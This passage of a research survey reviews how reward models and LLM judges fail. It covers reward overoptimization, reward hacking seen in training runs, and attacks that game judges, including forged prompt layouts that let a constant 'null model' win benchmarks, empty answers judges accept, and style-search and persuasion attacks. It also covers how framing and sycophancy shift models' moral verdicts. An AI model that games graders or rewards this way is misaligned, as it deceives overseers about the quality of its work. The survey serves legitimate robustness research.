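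Christian and colleagues compared these values with people's using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. It had recorded 1.8 million choices among more than 7,000 items. The reward models' rankings agreed only moderately with the visitors' (average rank correlation 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement) and more closely with each other's (0.55). Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not, but neither fact seems likely to explain a gap this large.

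Christian and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness is responsible. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in responses that annotators rejected as offensive, a reward model may learn to penalise the names themselves. They did not test this on training data, but another result fits it. A search for the lowest-scoring short answers found "Jews" both for a question about the greatest thing ever and for one about the worst. A model that had simply learned to rate the group as bad would probably score the name higher as an answer to the question about the worst thing. Low scores for both look more like a penalty on the word itself. A chat model trained on such scores might avoid mentioning the group even when doing so would be appropriate.

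Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, though a word's frequency has nothing to do with its merit as an answer. Christian and colleagues think this bias comes from the language models on which developers build reward models. These biases affect training even without an attacker, whenever a chat model happens to produce the words concerned.

### The chat model in training

Like a deliberate attacker, a chat model in training profits from the reward model's errors. So does simply picking the best of several responses, because the winner tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and a random error, both normally distributed around zero. Then the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

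$$E[\text{quality} \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(\text{quality})}{\text{Var}(\text{quality}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If quality and error vary equally, a response with a score of 4 has an expected quality of only 2. The rest of the score is expected error, and the error in the highest-scoring response tends to grow as one compares more responses. In this simple model, expected quality still always rises with the score. It can fall only if errors dominate among the highest scores, as they do in the responses that Adv-RM and the gibberish attack found.

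Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimization can go before quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the annotators. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and optimized responses against the smaller ones. They tracked the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For choosing the best of $n$ responses and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

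$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and reward model. The gold score first rises and then falls, while the score being optimized goes on rising. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where optimization has destroyed everything it gained. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

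Larger reward models and more comparisons made the gold score peak higher. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size learned almost nothing. A larger chat model gained less from training but did not exploit the reward model more. Developers use the KL penalty as a kind of perturbation budget, but here it only had the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Their gold model was also from the same GPT-3 family as the reward models it judged, so the experiment could not reveal errors that they all shared.

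Ordinary training exposes fewer flaws in a reward model than a deliberate attack does. As a comparison for Adv-RM, Bukharin and colleagues trained chat models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. By human judgment, only 18% to 24% of the overtrained models' responses were successful attacks. In the simulation, many such responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting.

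Similar curves appear in methods that train a chat model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The problem persists without a reward model because the chat model still has to extrapolate from a limited set of comparisons.

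Developers can also collect new human feedback on the chat model's latest responses and retrain the reward model on it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason in text before giving a score do better on validation tests than those that score immediately, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when a chat model trains against them. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models on images and text, found that larger chat models hacked rewards less often, but the rate was still 11.9% with the largest model (32 billion parameters) and the better reward design.

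Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the limit on KL divergence, $\sigma$ the spread of true quality among responses and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt, the average gain in quality is at most

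$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The data term arises because even a perfect reader of the comparisons could do no better than pick the best response they cover. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different responses, and the best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above the average. If we ignore $p$, increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the data, because optimization beyond that limit has no more information to use and can only exploit errors.

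The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results of experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons for much smaller reward models. The derivation assumes that knowing the quality of one response doesn't help predict the quality of any other, however similar. Real reward models are useful because they generalize from one response to others, so it is unclear why the rule fits so well or whether it would hold for human labels.

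## Attacks on LLM judges

Attacks on reward models can only make a response more appealing, but text inside an answer submitted to an LLM judge can also change how the judge interprets its task.

### Three ways to change a verdict

Suppose an LLM judge is grading a student's wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The student could use prompt injection, adding a sentence that orders the judge to give full marks. The student could also use imitation, replacing the solution with something that looks like the start of a good answer, such as a confident opening line with no working after it. Or the student could use persuasion, keeping the wrong solution and adding that an expert has checked it. The judge then still grades the solution, but the added sentence may influence the mark.

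Prompt injection makes a judge treat data as an instruction, which is not really a failure of judgment. A judge that follows an order to award 10 out of 10 has not assessed the answer, and would have awarded 1 if the order had said so. A judge that is persuaded does make an error of judgment, because it performs the right task on the right material but gives weight to something irrelevant. If a judge could never mistake submitted text for instructions, injection would stop working on it but persuasion would work as before. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, similarly distinguishes "instructive" attacks, which insert a command, from "content" attacks, which shift the verdict through the material itself.

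An ordinary image classifier receives no instructions, so prompt injection has no counterpart in the classic attacks on vision models. Imitation and persuasion are closer to those attacks, but imitation is hard to classify.

### A constant reply that won benchmarks

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from Zheng and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison of injection and persuasion on one judge. The team submitted "null models", which ignore the question and always return the same text, to three popular benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 compared this text with a real model's replies to 805 requests. A human judge would never prefer the null model.

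A null model gives the same reply to every prompt. When that reply contained only praise for its accuracy and clarity, it won less than 1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. A plain order to name the null model as the winner did no better. The successful reply copied the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the real comparison seemed to end and a new one seemed to begin, with a forged request and empty answers. GPT-4 then judged the forged comparison, and its tendency to prefer the first of two equal answers made the null model win.

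This reply won 59.5% of comparisons, or 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length, which favours short replies. Adding a prefix found by random search raised the corrected figure to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, against 82.6 for the best real model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 8.96.

GPT-4 rejected the same kind of useless reply whenever it could tell where the reply began and ended, so its judgment of quality was not at fault. The plain order failed, so GPT-4 did not obey every command it read, but it could not keep track of which parts of the prompt came from the benchmark.

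### Fifteen attacks on eight kinds of task

The RobustJudge framework of Li and colleagues compares a larger set of 15 attacks. Eight alter a deliberately poor answer in a fixed way, for example by inserting a command, a fake ending or fake reasoning. The other seven search for effective text using the judge's scores, the judge's output probabilities or another model's gradients.

In Li and colleagues' machine translation tests, the most effective attack was a fixed one that combined several kinds of insertion. It ranked first against all four judges on every measure. Attacks that used gradients or searched the vocabulary did poorly, lowering the corrected score on average for all four judges. In image classification, by contrast, optimized attacks are the strongest. However, Li and colleagues gave each search a fixed budget, and some searches ran on a different model from the judge they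 were meant to fool. The result shows that hand-written attacks that take little compute are enough against these judges, but not that a longer search would fail.

The attacks' success varied widely by task. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the judge failed to prefer the reference answer in 74.0% of comparisons for code summarization, 69.6% for text summarization and 61.7% for code generation. The rate was 44.9% for translating code between programming languages, 35.3% for machine translation, and between 28.3% and 30.9% for logical reasoning, mathematics and knowledge recall. The rates for both kinds of summarization were well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the attacked judges were favoring the bad answer rather than choosing at random.

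Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the judging criteria. Scoring a summary requires balancing partly subjective qualities such as fluency, relevance and completeness, and a superficial trick is hard to distinguish from real quality, whereas a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. If this explanation is correct, value judgments would be easier to attack the further they are from checkable facts.

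The data support this only loosely. Within mathematics, failure rates ranged from 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B to 60.0% for Mistral-7B. That 53-point gap between two judges on one task is larger than the 46-point gap between the most and least vulnerable tasks. The order of the tasks doesn't quite fit either. Whether a program works is a matter of fact, but judges did much worse on code generation than on translation, where fluency counts. Vulnerability may depend on whether the judge can check the answer by reading it, since none of these judges could run the code. The rates also include the judges' ordinary mistakes, which probably differ between tasks.

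The wording of a judge's instructions can affect its robustness as much as the task does. Li and colleagues repeated the translation test with several widely used prompts. Against an attack that makes the answer appear to have ended, Mistral-7B's failure rate was 37.5% with one prompt and 96.25% with another. Llama-3.1-8B's rate went from 6.67% to 73.33%, but a different prompt produced the higher rate. Any figure for a judge's robustness therefore needs to specify the prompt.

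Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial product, two versions of a judge that Alibaba Cloud offers as a service. Several standard attacks barely changed the scores, and an adaptive search that used the scores to rewrite a flawed answer had little effect either. They then added long stretches of irrelevant, repetitive text to the rewritten answer, and the scores swung up and down as the text grew longer. At one length, the more advanced version's average over five criteria nearly reached 9 out of 10, and at two others its overall score dropped to about 1. This was a single example, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. The added text contained no command or argument for the answer, so the attack doesn't fit well under either injection or persuasion.

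### Empty answers

Some LLM judges accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered this by accident when a training run failed because of reward hacking, with no attacker involved. They were training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge to compare each response with a reference answer. The responses suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained model's responses consisted only of a two-word heading announcing a thought process. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses as correct.

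Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such inputs on five collections of questions. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and six were words or stock phrases, in several languages, that introduce a solution. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the submission, and had to determine whether the submission matched the reference answer. None of the inputs contained an answer, so every "yes" was clearly an error.

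| Judge | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst combination of input and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

These inputs may work on GPT-4o by imitating the form of a good answer. On primary-school arithmetic, it accepted one opening phrase in 53.6% of cases but a comma in only 0.3%. Imitation does not explain the results for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted a blank space, an input that imitates nothing, in 89.0% of the same cases, almost as often as it accepted the most successful phrase (90.9%).

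Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation. They noticed that Claude 4 sometimes solved the problem itself and compared the reference answer with its own result instead of with the submission. Large models may do this often. If they do, hiding the question should help, because the judge would have nothing to solve. Without the question, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder school mathematics. On open-ended questions from many subjects, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

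The explanation doesn't fit every model. Llama-3-70B accepted empty answers to 89.1% of olympiad problems, most of which it could hardly have solved. Where the explanation does hold, the judge performed a different task from the one it was given. This error fits neither type described above, because nobody gave the judge a new instruction and it did not overrate the submission.

This particular weakness seems easy to repair. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary verdicts had an average error rate of 1.1%. Adding 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers to the training data reduced the rate to 0.1%, even though the test inputs were not among those sentences.

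### Searching for a judge's taste in style

Imitation can also make a good answer look better. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that learns which style changes a particular judge rewards. It chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as changes in length or tone, that are meant to preserve the meaning. Another language model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and the attack keeps the best versions and tries again, 25 times in all.

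The choice of edit is a "contextual bandit" problem, named after slot machines whose payouts a gambler has to learn by playing. If the vector $x$ describes the question and the current answer, the attack picks the edit $b$ with the highest value of

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_b + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the predicted rise in score from this edit, based on earlier tries. The second is large when the attack has rarely tried the edit on similar answers ($A_b$ records those tries). $\alpha$ sets how much the attack explores. The method has access only to the judge's scores.

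The attack raised scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points on a nine-point scale against o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.3-70B. Standard prompt injections raised them by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that style is the more dangerous weakness because modern judges have been trained to detect injected commands but not to ignore style.

The comparison favours the style attack, which was tried 25 times, while each injection was tried once. PAIR, an older method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its attack, was also given 25 tries and raised scores by 0.9 to 1.9 points. Against DeepSeek-R1, it raised scores by 1.86 points, almost as much as the style attack (1.91). Picking the best of many tries also raises a score by itself. If a judge's scores for equally good versions vary with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 25 will score about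 one point above the average.

A second experiment, on automated reviews of machine learning papers, included controls for this. DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 6.84 when the attack could only rewrite the text for clarity, to 7.31 when it chose among the eight edits at random, and to 7.63 when it used what it had learned to choose among them. More than half of the gain therefore came from repeated rewriting for clarity, which may have made the papers better. With o3-mini as the reviewer, the full attack gained only 0.24 points.

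The judges all gave higher scores to longer answers and italics, but they differed on other features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B gave higher scores to text with more special characters, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 gave lower ones. Edits that succeeded against one judge mostly failed against the others, much as Bukharin and colleagues found for reward models. Where the edits add nothing to an answer, raising its score is a failure of judgment in the strict sense, because the judge is grading the answer it was meant to grade but rewarding irrelevant features.

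### Persuasion

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language changes how LLM judges score mathematics, where it should have no effect. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics collections, and asked 14 LLM judges to score the solutions from 0 to 5. Then they added sentences that used one of seven persuasion techniques but didn't affect whether the mathematics was correct, and asked the judges to score the solutions again.

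Hwang and colleagues published detailed results for four judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. With six collections, that gives 24 cases for each technique. They rank the techniques by the average rise, counting only the cases where the score rose. The last column of the table averages all 24 published changes, including the falls.

| Technique | What the added text does | Average rise where the score rose | Average change in all cases |
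|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Refers to the judge's own earlier verdicts | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | Claims an expert's approval | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for effort to be rewarded | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Appeals to the judge's role as a logical model | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | Claims that most people agree | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 1.21% | +0.4% |
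| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 0.89% | −1.0% |

On balance, claiming majority support and asking for pity lowered scores. GPT-4o scored solutions 2.6% to 6.5% lower on all six collections when told that most people agreed with them. Averaged over all seven techniques, persuasion lowered GPT-4o's scores by 0.7%.

The largest rise from a single technique was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5's average score on 40 competition problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised one judge's scores by up to 10.6%. These effects are small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. Without any persuasion, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions an average of about 4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them about 3. A wrong solution can fairly earn some credit for sound steps, but a score of 4 is too high.

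They are also small compared with injection. The most effective technique moved the score by about a tenth of a point on average, or 2% of the scale. In RobustJudge, a command to ignore the context moved the corrected score of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 86% of the scale. The tasks and judges differed, so the ratio means little, but the null models produced a similar contrast with a single judge.

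The contrast arises because a successful injection can dictate any verdict, whereas persuasion competes with everything else the judge notices about the answer, including the mistake. Weaker persuasion can change the verdict when two answers are close in quality. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge compared pairs of solutions to 100 problems, appealing to the judge's earlier verdicts raised one side's share of wins from 36% to 42%. Other people's approval should also count for nothing when judging mathematics, though it may count for something when judging a quarrel.

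### Larger judges and longer reasoning

These studies don't show that larger judges are reliably less vulnerable to attack. The judges they tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the evidence covers the trend among older models rather than the best current ones.

The cleanest comparison uses Qwen2.5 models that differ mainly in size. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty answers. But its verdicts on real answers hardly agreed with people's, so it was probably rejecting anything that did not match the reference word for word. Models accepted empty answers much more often at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, less often at 7 to 14 billion, and more often again at 32 and 72 billion. The last rise may occur because larger judges solve the problem themselves, which smaller ones cannot do.

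Other comparisons give mixed results. Li and colleagues tested two sizes of JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for judging. Attacks succeeded in 76.67% of cases against the version with 7 billion parameters and in 62.26% against the version with 13 billion. Training for judging did not help in general, since specialised judges and general-purpose models had almost the same average rate, about 75.5%, and the scores of the specialised ones moved about twice as far. Hwang and colleagues found that persuasion worked more often on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters than on the version with 8 billion, and more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. Maloyan found open-weight models consistently more vulnerable to injection than commercial ones. An evolutionary search succeeded in up to 73.8% of cases against Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model. The commercial models differ from the others in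 training as well as size, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Reasoning before the verdict has mixed effects too. The reasoning model o1 accepted fewer empty answers than any other general-purpose judge that Zhao and colleagues tested. But when they asked ordinary models to reason step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. In RobustJudge, 92.10% of attacks succeeded against gpt-oss-120B, which reasons before it answers, a higher rate than the average for either general-purpose or specialised judges. Attacks on GPT-5 also had a high success rate, but they changed its scores much less.

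Reasoning can even make a judge easier to persuade. When Hwang and colleagues asked a judge to explain its reasoning, it tended to repeat the persuasive sentence in its justification, and the score rose further. Zhao and colleagues cite a related finding that reasoning models favour the second of two answers more often when a phrase imitating a pause for thought is placed between them.

*SLMJury* (2026) gave small judges six personas meant to distort their verdicts and found that some judges were stable and others fragile. The accuracy of Qwen3-14B, which had almost no room to reason, stayed between 89.32% and 89.40% under all six. Phi-4-mini, a weaker model with an 8,192-token reasoning budget, fell from 87.61% to 75.70% under a persona that demanded strictness, because its reasoning began to cast doubt on correct answers. *SLMJury* suggests that each additional reasoning step gives the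 persona another chance to steer the judge. This test is less like an outside attack than the others, because someone who writes only the submitted answer normally can't choose the judge's persona.

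## Moral verdicts under framing, irrelevant detail and persuasion

When someone asks a chat model who was at fault in a quarrel, the model usually has only one person's account and no correct answer to check it against. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured how much the wording of that account affects the verdict. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write eleven edited versions of each of 2,939 Reddit posts, then collected 129,156 verdicts on these versions from four models released in 2024 or 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B).

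### Eleven edits to Reddit quarrels

The edits are a fair test only if they leave the central conflict unchanged, so two reviewers read 100 of the edited posts. Both found the conflict intact in all 100, and 94 posts passed overall with both reviewers. But one reviewer saw unintended changes in 19 posts and the other in 8, and their rate of agreement implies that they had only one of these posts in common.

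The table gives the share of verdicts that differed from a model's usual verdict on the unedited post.

| Kind of edit | What the edit does | Verdicts flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Changes a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Surface | Removes a minor sentence | 7.9% |
| Surface | Adds an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| For the narrator | Says that other people support the narrator | 9.1% |
| For the narrator | Says that the other party has done this before | 10.6% |
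| For the narrator | Has the narrator claim to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% |
| Against the narrator | Has the narrator express guilt | 10.5% |
| Against the narrator | Says that other people blame the narrator | 11.6% |
| Against the narrator | Has the narrator admit to having done this before | 12.1% |
| Point of view | Retells the story in the first person without Reddit language | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Retells the story in the third person | 27.3% |

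The surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, much of which could be chance. The study counted all these flips in the same way, so the surface rate can serve as a noise floor for the other edits. The six persuasion edits flipped 10.8% on average, a small effect by that standard because it is 3.3 percentage points above the floor.

The two point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts on average, from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B. Point of view can't explain all of these flips, because Reddit posts are normally in the first person. The first-person edit mostly removed the forum's slang, yet it flipped 21.3%. The instructions also changed, from asking whether the narrator was "the asshole" in the original posts to asking whether the narrator was in the wrong in the first-person versions. Someone can be in the wrong without being an asshole, so some of these flips may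 be correct answers to a different question. Moving to the third person added only six percentage points, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva say that third-person narration works much like a change in the task's format.

When narrators claimed innocence, the share of verdicts blaming only them rose by 1.9 percentage points. In one post, a man makes tea for his girlfriend, who gets anxious from caffeine, and upsets her by asking whether she is sure she wants it. Three of the four models first found no one at fault. When an edit replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three models blamed him.

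Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat self-defence as a sign of low credibility. A simpler explanation may be that the edit makes the narrator less remorseful as well as more defensive, and many people would judge such a narrator more harshly. Gemini's instructions for this edit were to remove any sentence in which the narrator expressed doubt, and in another post it deleted a line about feeling bad for blowing up. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to add the claim of innocence without deleting anything.

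Reports that other people blamed the narrator shifted verdicts the most in one direction, by 4.3 points towards blame. An admission of having done the same thing before had a smaller effect, although it is much better evidence than the opinion of unnamed friends.

### Why ambiguous cases flip

Unstable verdicts occurred mostly on posts where the model's probability was already split fairly evenly between verdicts. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and gives one of them with a probability of 55%. An edit that lowers the log-odds of that verdict by 0.5 reduces its probability to 43%, which makes the other verdict more likely. If the probability had started at 95%, the same edit would have reduced it to 92%, and the verdict would nearly always have stayed the same.

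To test this, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 15 verdicts from each model on each of 200 unedited posts and calculated the normalized entropy

$$\text{NE} = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of verdicts with label $k$. The result is 0 if all the verdicts are the same and 1 if all five labels are equally common. Ten verdicts of one kind and five of another give about 0.4. At an entropy of 0.05, the predicted flip rate under the edits was 15% to 25%, depending on the model, and at 0.4 it was 35% to 55%. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 (the paper's abstract gives higher values).

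The flip rate also depended on the type of verdict. It was lowest, at 8.9%, for verdicts that blamed the other party, compared with 29.8% for verdicts against the narrator, 50.6% for those that blamed everyone and 54.0% for those that blamed no one. These figures can't all apply to the full dataset. More than half the original verdicts blamed the other party, so the figures imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the reported rate is 12.4%. The ranking is more plausible, because a verdict that spreads the blame lies between the two one-sided verdicts and a push in either direction can change it.

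The models also disagreed with each other on many of these posts. On unedited posts, pairs of models gave the same verdict 70.8% of the time on average. When an edit flipped at least one model's verdict, agreement between models rose by 1.8 points, which suggests that some flips moved an outlier to the majority verdict.

The stability of a language model's moral reasoning may affect its susceptibility to some kinds of persuasion more than others. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the effects of three persuasion techniques on stable and unstable lines of moral reasoning. Susceptibility differed between the two groups by a factor of 2.00 for pseudo-empirical arguments about consequences, but only 1.05 for appeals to authority and 1.21 for appeals to emotion.

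### Changing the form of the question

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept each story the same and changed how they asked for the verdict, using 1,200 original and edited posts. On the unedited posts, 22.8% of verdicts changed when the model had to explain itself before choosing a label instead of afterwards. Moving the same instructions into the system message, a field developers use for standing instructions, changed 22.5%. Removing the instructions, so that the model just replied to the story, changed 55.0%. In the full sample, only 35.7% of cases had the same verdict in all three formats.

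That last figure exaggerates the instability somewhat. It seems to include the free-form replies, which another model sorted into the five categories. In a check of 59 replies, that model's labels matched one human rater's on 47.5% and the other's on 55.9%, while the raters agreed with each other on 67.8%. The sample also contained equal numbers of posts for each of four verdicts, so posts with the stable verdict, which blames the other party, were rarer than in the full dataset. With the full dataset's mix of verdicts, the share of matching cases would probably be nearer 40%. Without the free-form replies and the edited posts, 64.8% of verdicts were the same in all three remaining formats.

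These formats therefore changed verdicts about as often as the point-of-view edits did. Only the free-form version clearly had a larger effect. Part of that effect was a drop in verdicts blaming only the narrator, from 38.2% with instructions to 9.2% without them. This drop is reliable because the sorting was much more accurate on the simple question of whether a reply blamed the narrator.

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgments of language models do not hold up.

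The wording of a yes-or-no question can also bias a model's verdict. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media, which gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One version of the question asks whether to leave the call to help, and the other asks whether to stay on the call rather than help. The models tended to answer "no" to both versions of such questions, a bias the study did not find in people. This is a clear failure of invariance, because no moral theory can make both answers right.

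People share the other bias, a preference for doing nothing, but it was stronger in the models. The first study in the preprint *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the patterns held across models, prompting methods and types of dilemma. The paper's abstract, reprinted by Ethical Psychology (2025), reports some evidence that both biases arise when developers fine-tune a language model into a chatbot.

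### Longer reasoning

The verdicts of models that reason at length also depend on the format. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four such models, o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on the same 1,200 posts. The models' verdicts flipped in 19.4% of cases, only slightly less often than the 22% to 28% for ordinary models between structured formats.

Three of these models show their reasoning, which gave the researchers 9,831 traces to examine. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for checks, such as comparing the conclusion with the facts or considering another interpretation, and it found them in 45.8% of traces. When one model checked its answer on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time, so whether a model checked its answer depended mostly on the post.

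Verdicts were less stable when the models checked their answers. On posts where the models checked their answer in all three formats, the verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% on posts where they never checked. Ambiguous stories probably cause both the checking and the changes of verdict, so this doesn't mean that checking makes verdicts worse. But the checks evidently did not resolve the ambiguity. QwQ-32B, which often interrupted itself to reconsider, had the least stable verdicts of the four models, with a flip rate of 22.9%.

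### Siding with the narrator

Models blamed the narrator least when the prompt gave no list of labels, which is how ordinary users ask for advice. When one version of the prompt led a model to blame the narrator and the other led it to clear them, the free-form reply was the one that cleared the narrator in 775 cases and the structured reply was in 100. In ordinary use, the models tended to offer support and practical advice.

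This leniency does not always go to the person who deserves it. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), cited by Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, tested chat models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When models received opposing framings of the same Reddit conflicts, they affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. Reassuring both sides can be right when nobody was at fault. Otherwise, at least one person gets bad advice, and neither can notice because each sees only one reply.

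Telling the story gives the narrator more influence than a single sentence of self-defence can, so Cheng's result need not conflict with the finding that claims of innocence backfire.

### Context that changes people's judgments

Some edits ought to affect a moral verdict, at least on some moral views. Sauter and Schirmer tested whether such edits affect models as they affect people. They took 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader when that is the only way to save a group of hostages. GPT-4o then wrote versions with the same three kinds of added context as in their survey of people (benefits, suffering or a close relationship), wherever the change made sense. If $x$ is the original dilemma, $v(x)$ the altered one and $a^*$ the action that breaks the rule, the shift is

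$$P(a^* \mid v(x)) - P(a^* \mid x)$$

Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, ten for each combination of three question formats and two option orders. Averaging these answers should cancel much of the sensitivity to format described above.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Nearly all the models became more likely to break it when the context changed, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The table compares their average shifts, calculated from the published averages for each developer, with the shifts in the survey of 132 people.

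| Added context | 22 models, 108 dilemmas | 132 people, 20 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of breaking the rule | about 10 points | 8.3 points |
| Vivid suffering | about 6 points | 10.5 points |
| A close relationship | about 5 points | 12.2 points |

Models responded most to explicit benefits, while people seemed to respond most to relationships. The human ranking is uncertain because the margins of error for the three shifts overlap heavily. Participants, mostly Europeans under 35, were also told to go with their first intuition, which may have favoured emotion over calculation. These results don't suggest that models are more sensitive than people to every kind of context, even though models have a stronger preference for inaction.

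People and models responded very differently to some individual dilemmas, which the averages don't show. In one about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's answers shifted moderately when the dilemma stated the harm that a ban would prevent, but some models completely reversed their answer. When a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were at risk, the added context changed people's answers a lot but had almost no effect on the models' answers.

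Models that rarely broke the rule in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. Agreeing with people on the original dilemmas also did not mean that a model shifted on the same dilemmas as they did. GPT-5.1 agreed with the majority of people on 45% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts were almost unrelated to theirs (correlations of 0.03 to 0.11). With only 20 dilemmas, though, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 0.44. Turning on GPT-5.1's reasoning mode changed its average shifts by less than 1.5 points.

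Sauter and Schirmer could also control the shifts by changing a model's internal activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, they subtracted the activity for an original dilemma from the activity for its altered version, and averaged these differences into a single direction. Adding this direction while the model answered made its shifts larger, and subtracting it removed or even reversed them. The intervention lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. Anyone with access to a model's parameters could therefore make it more or less responsive to a given kind of context without changing the dilemma's wording.

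### Nudges towards better and worse answers

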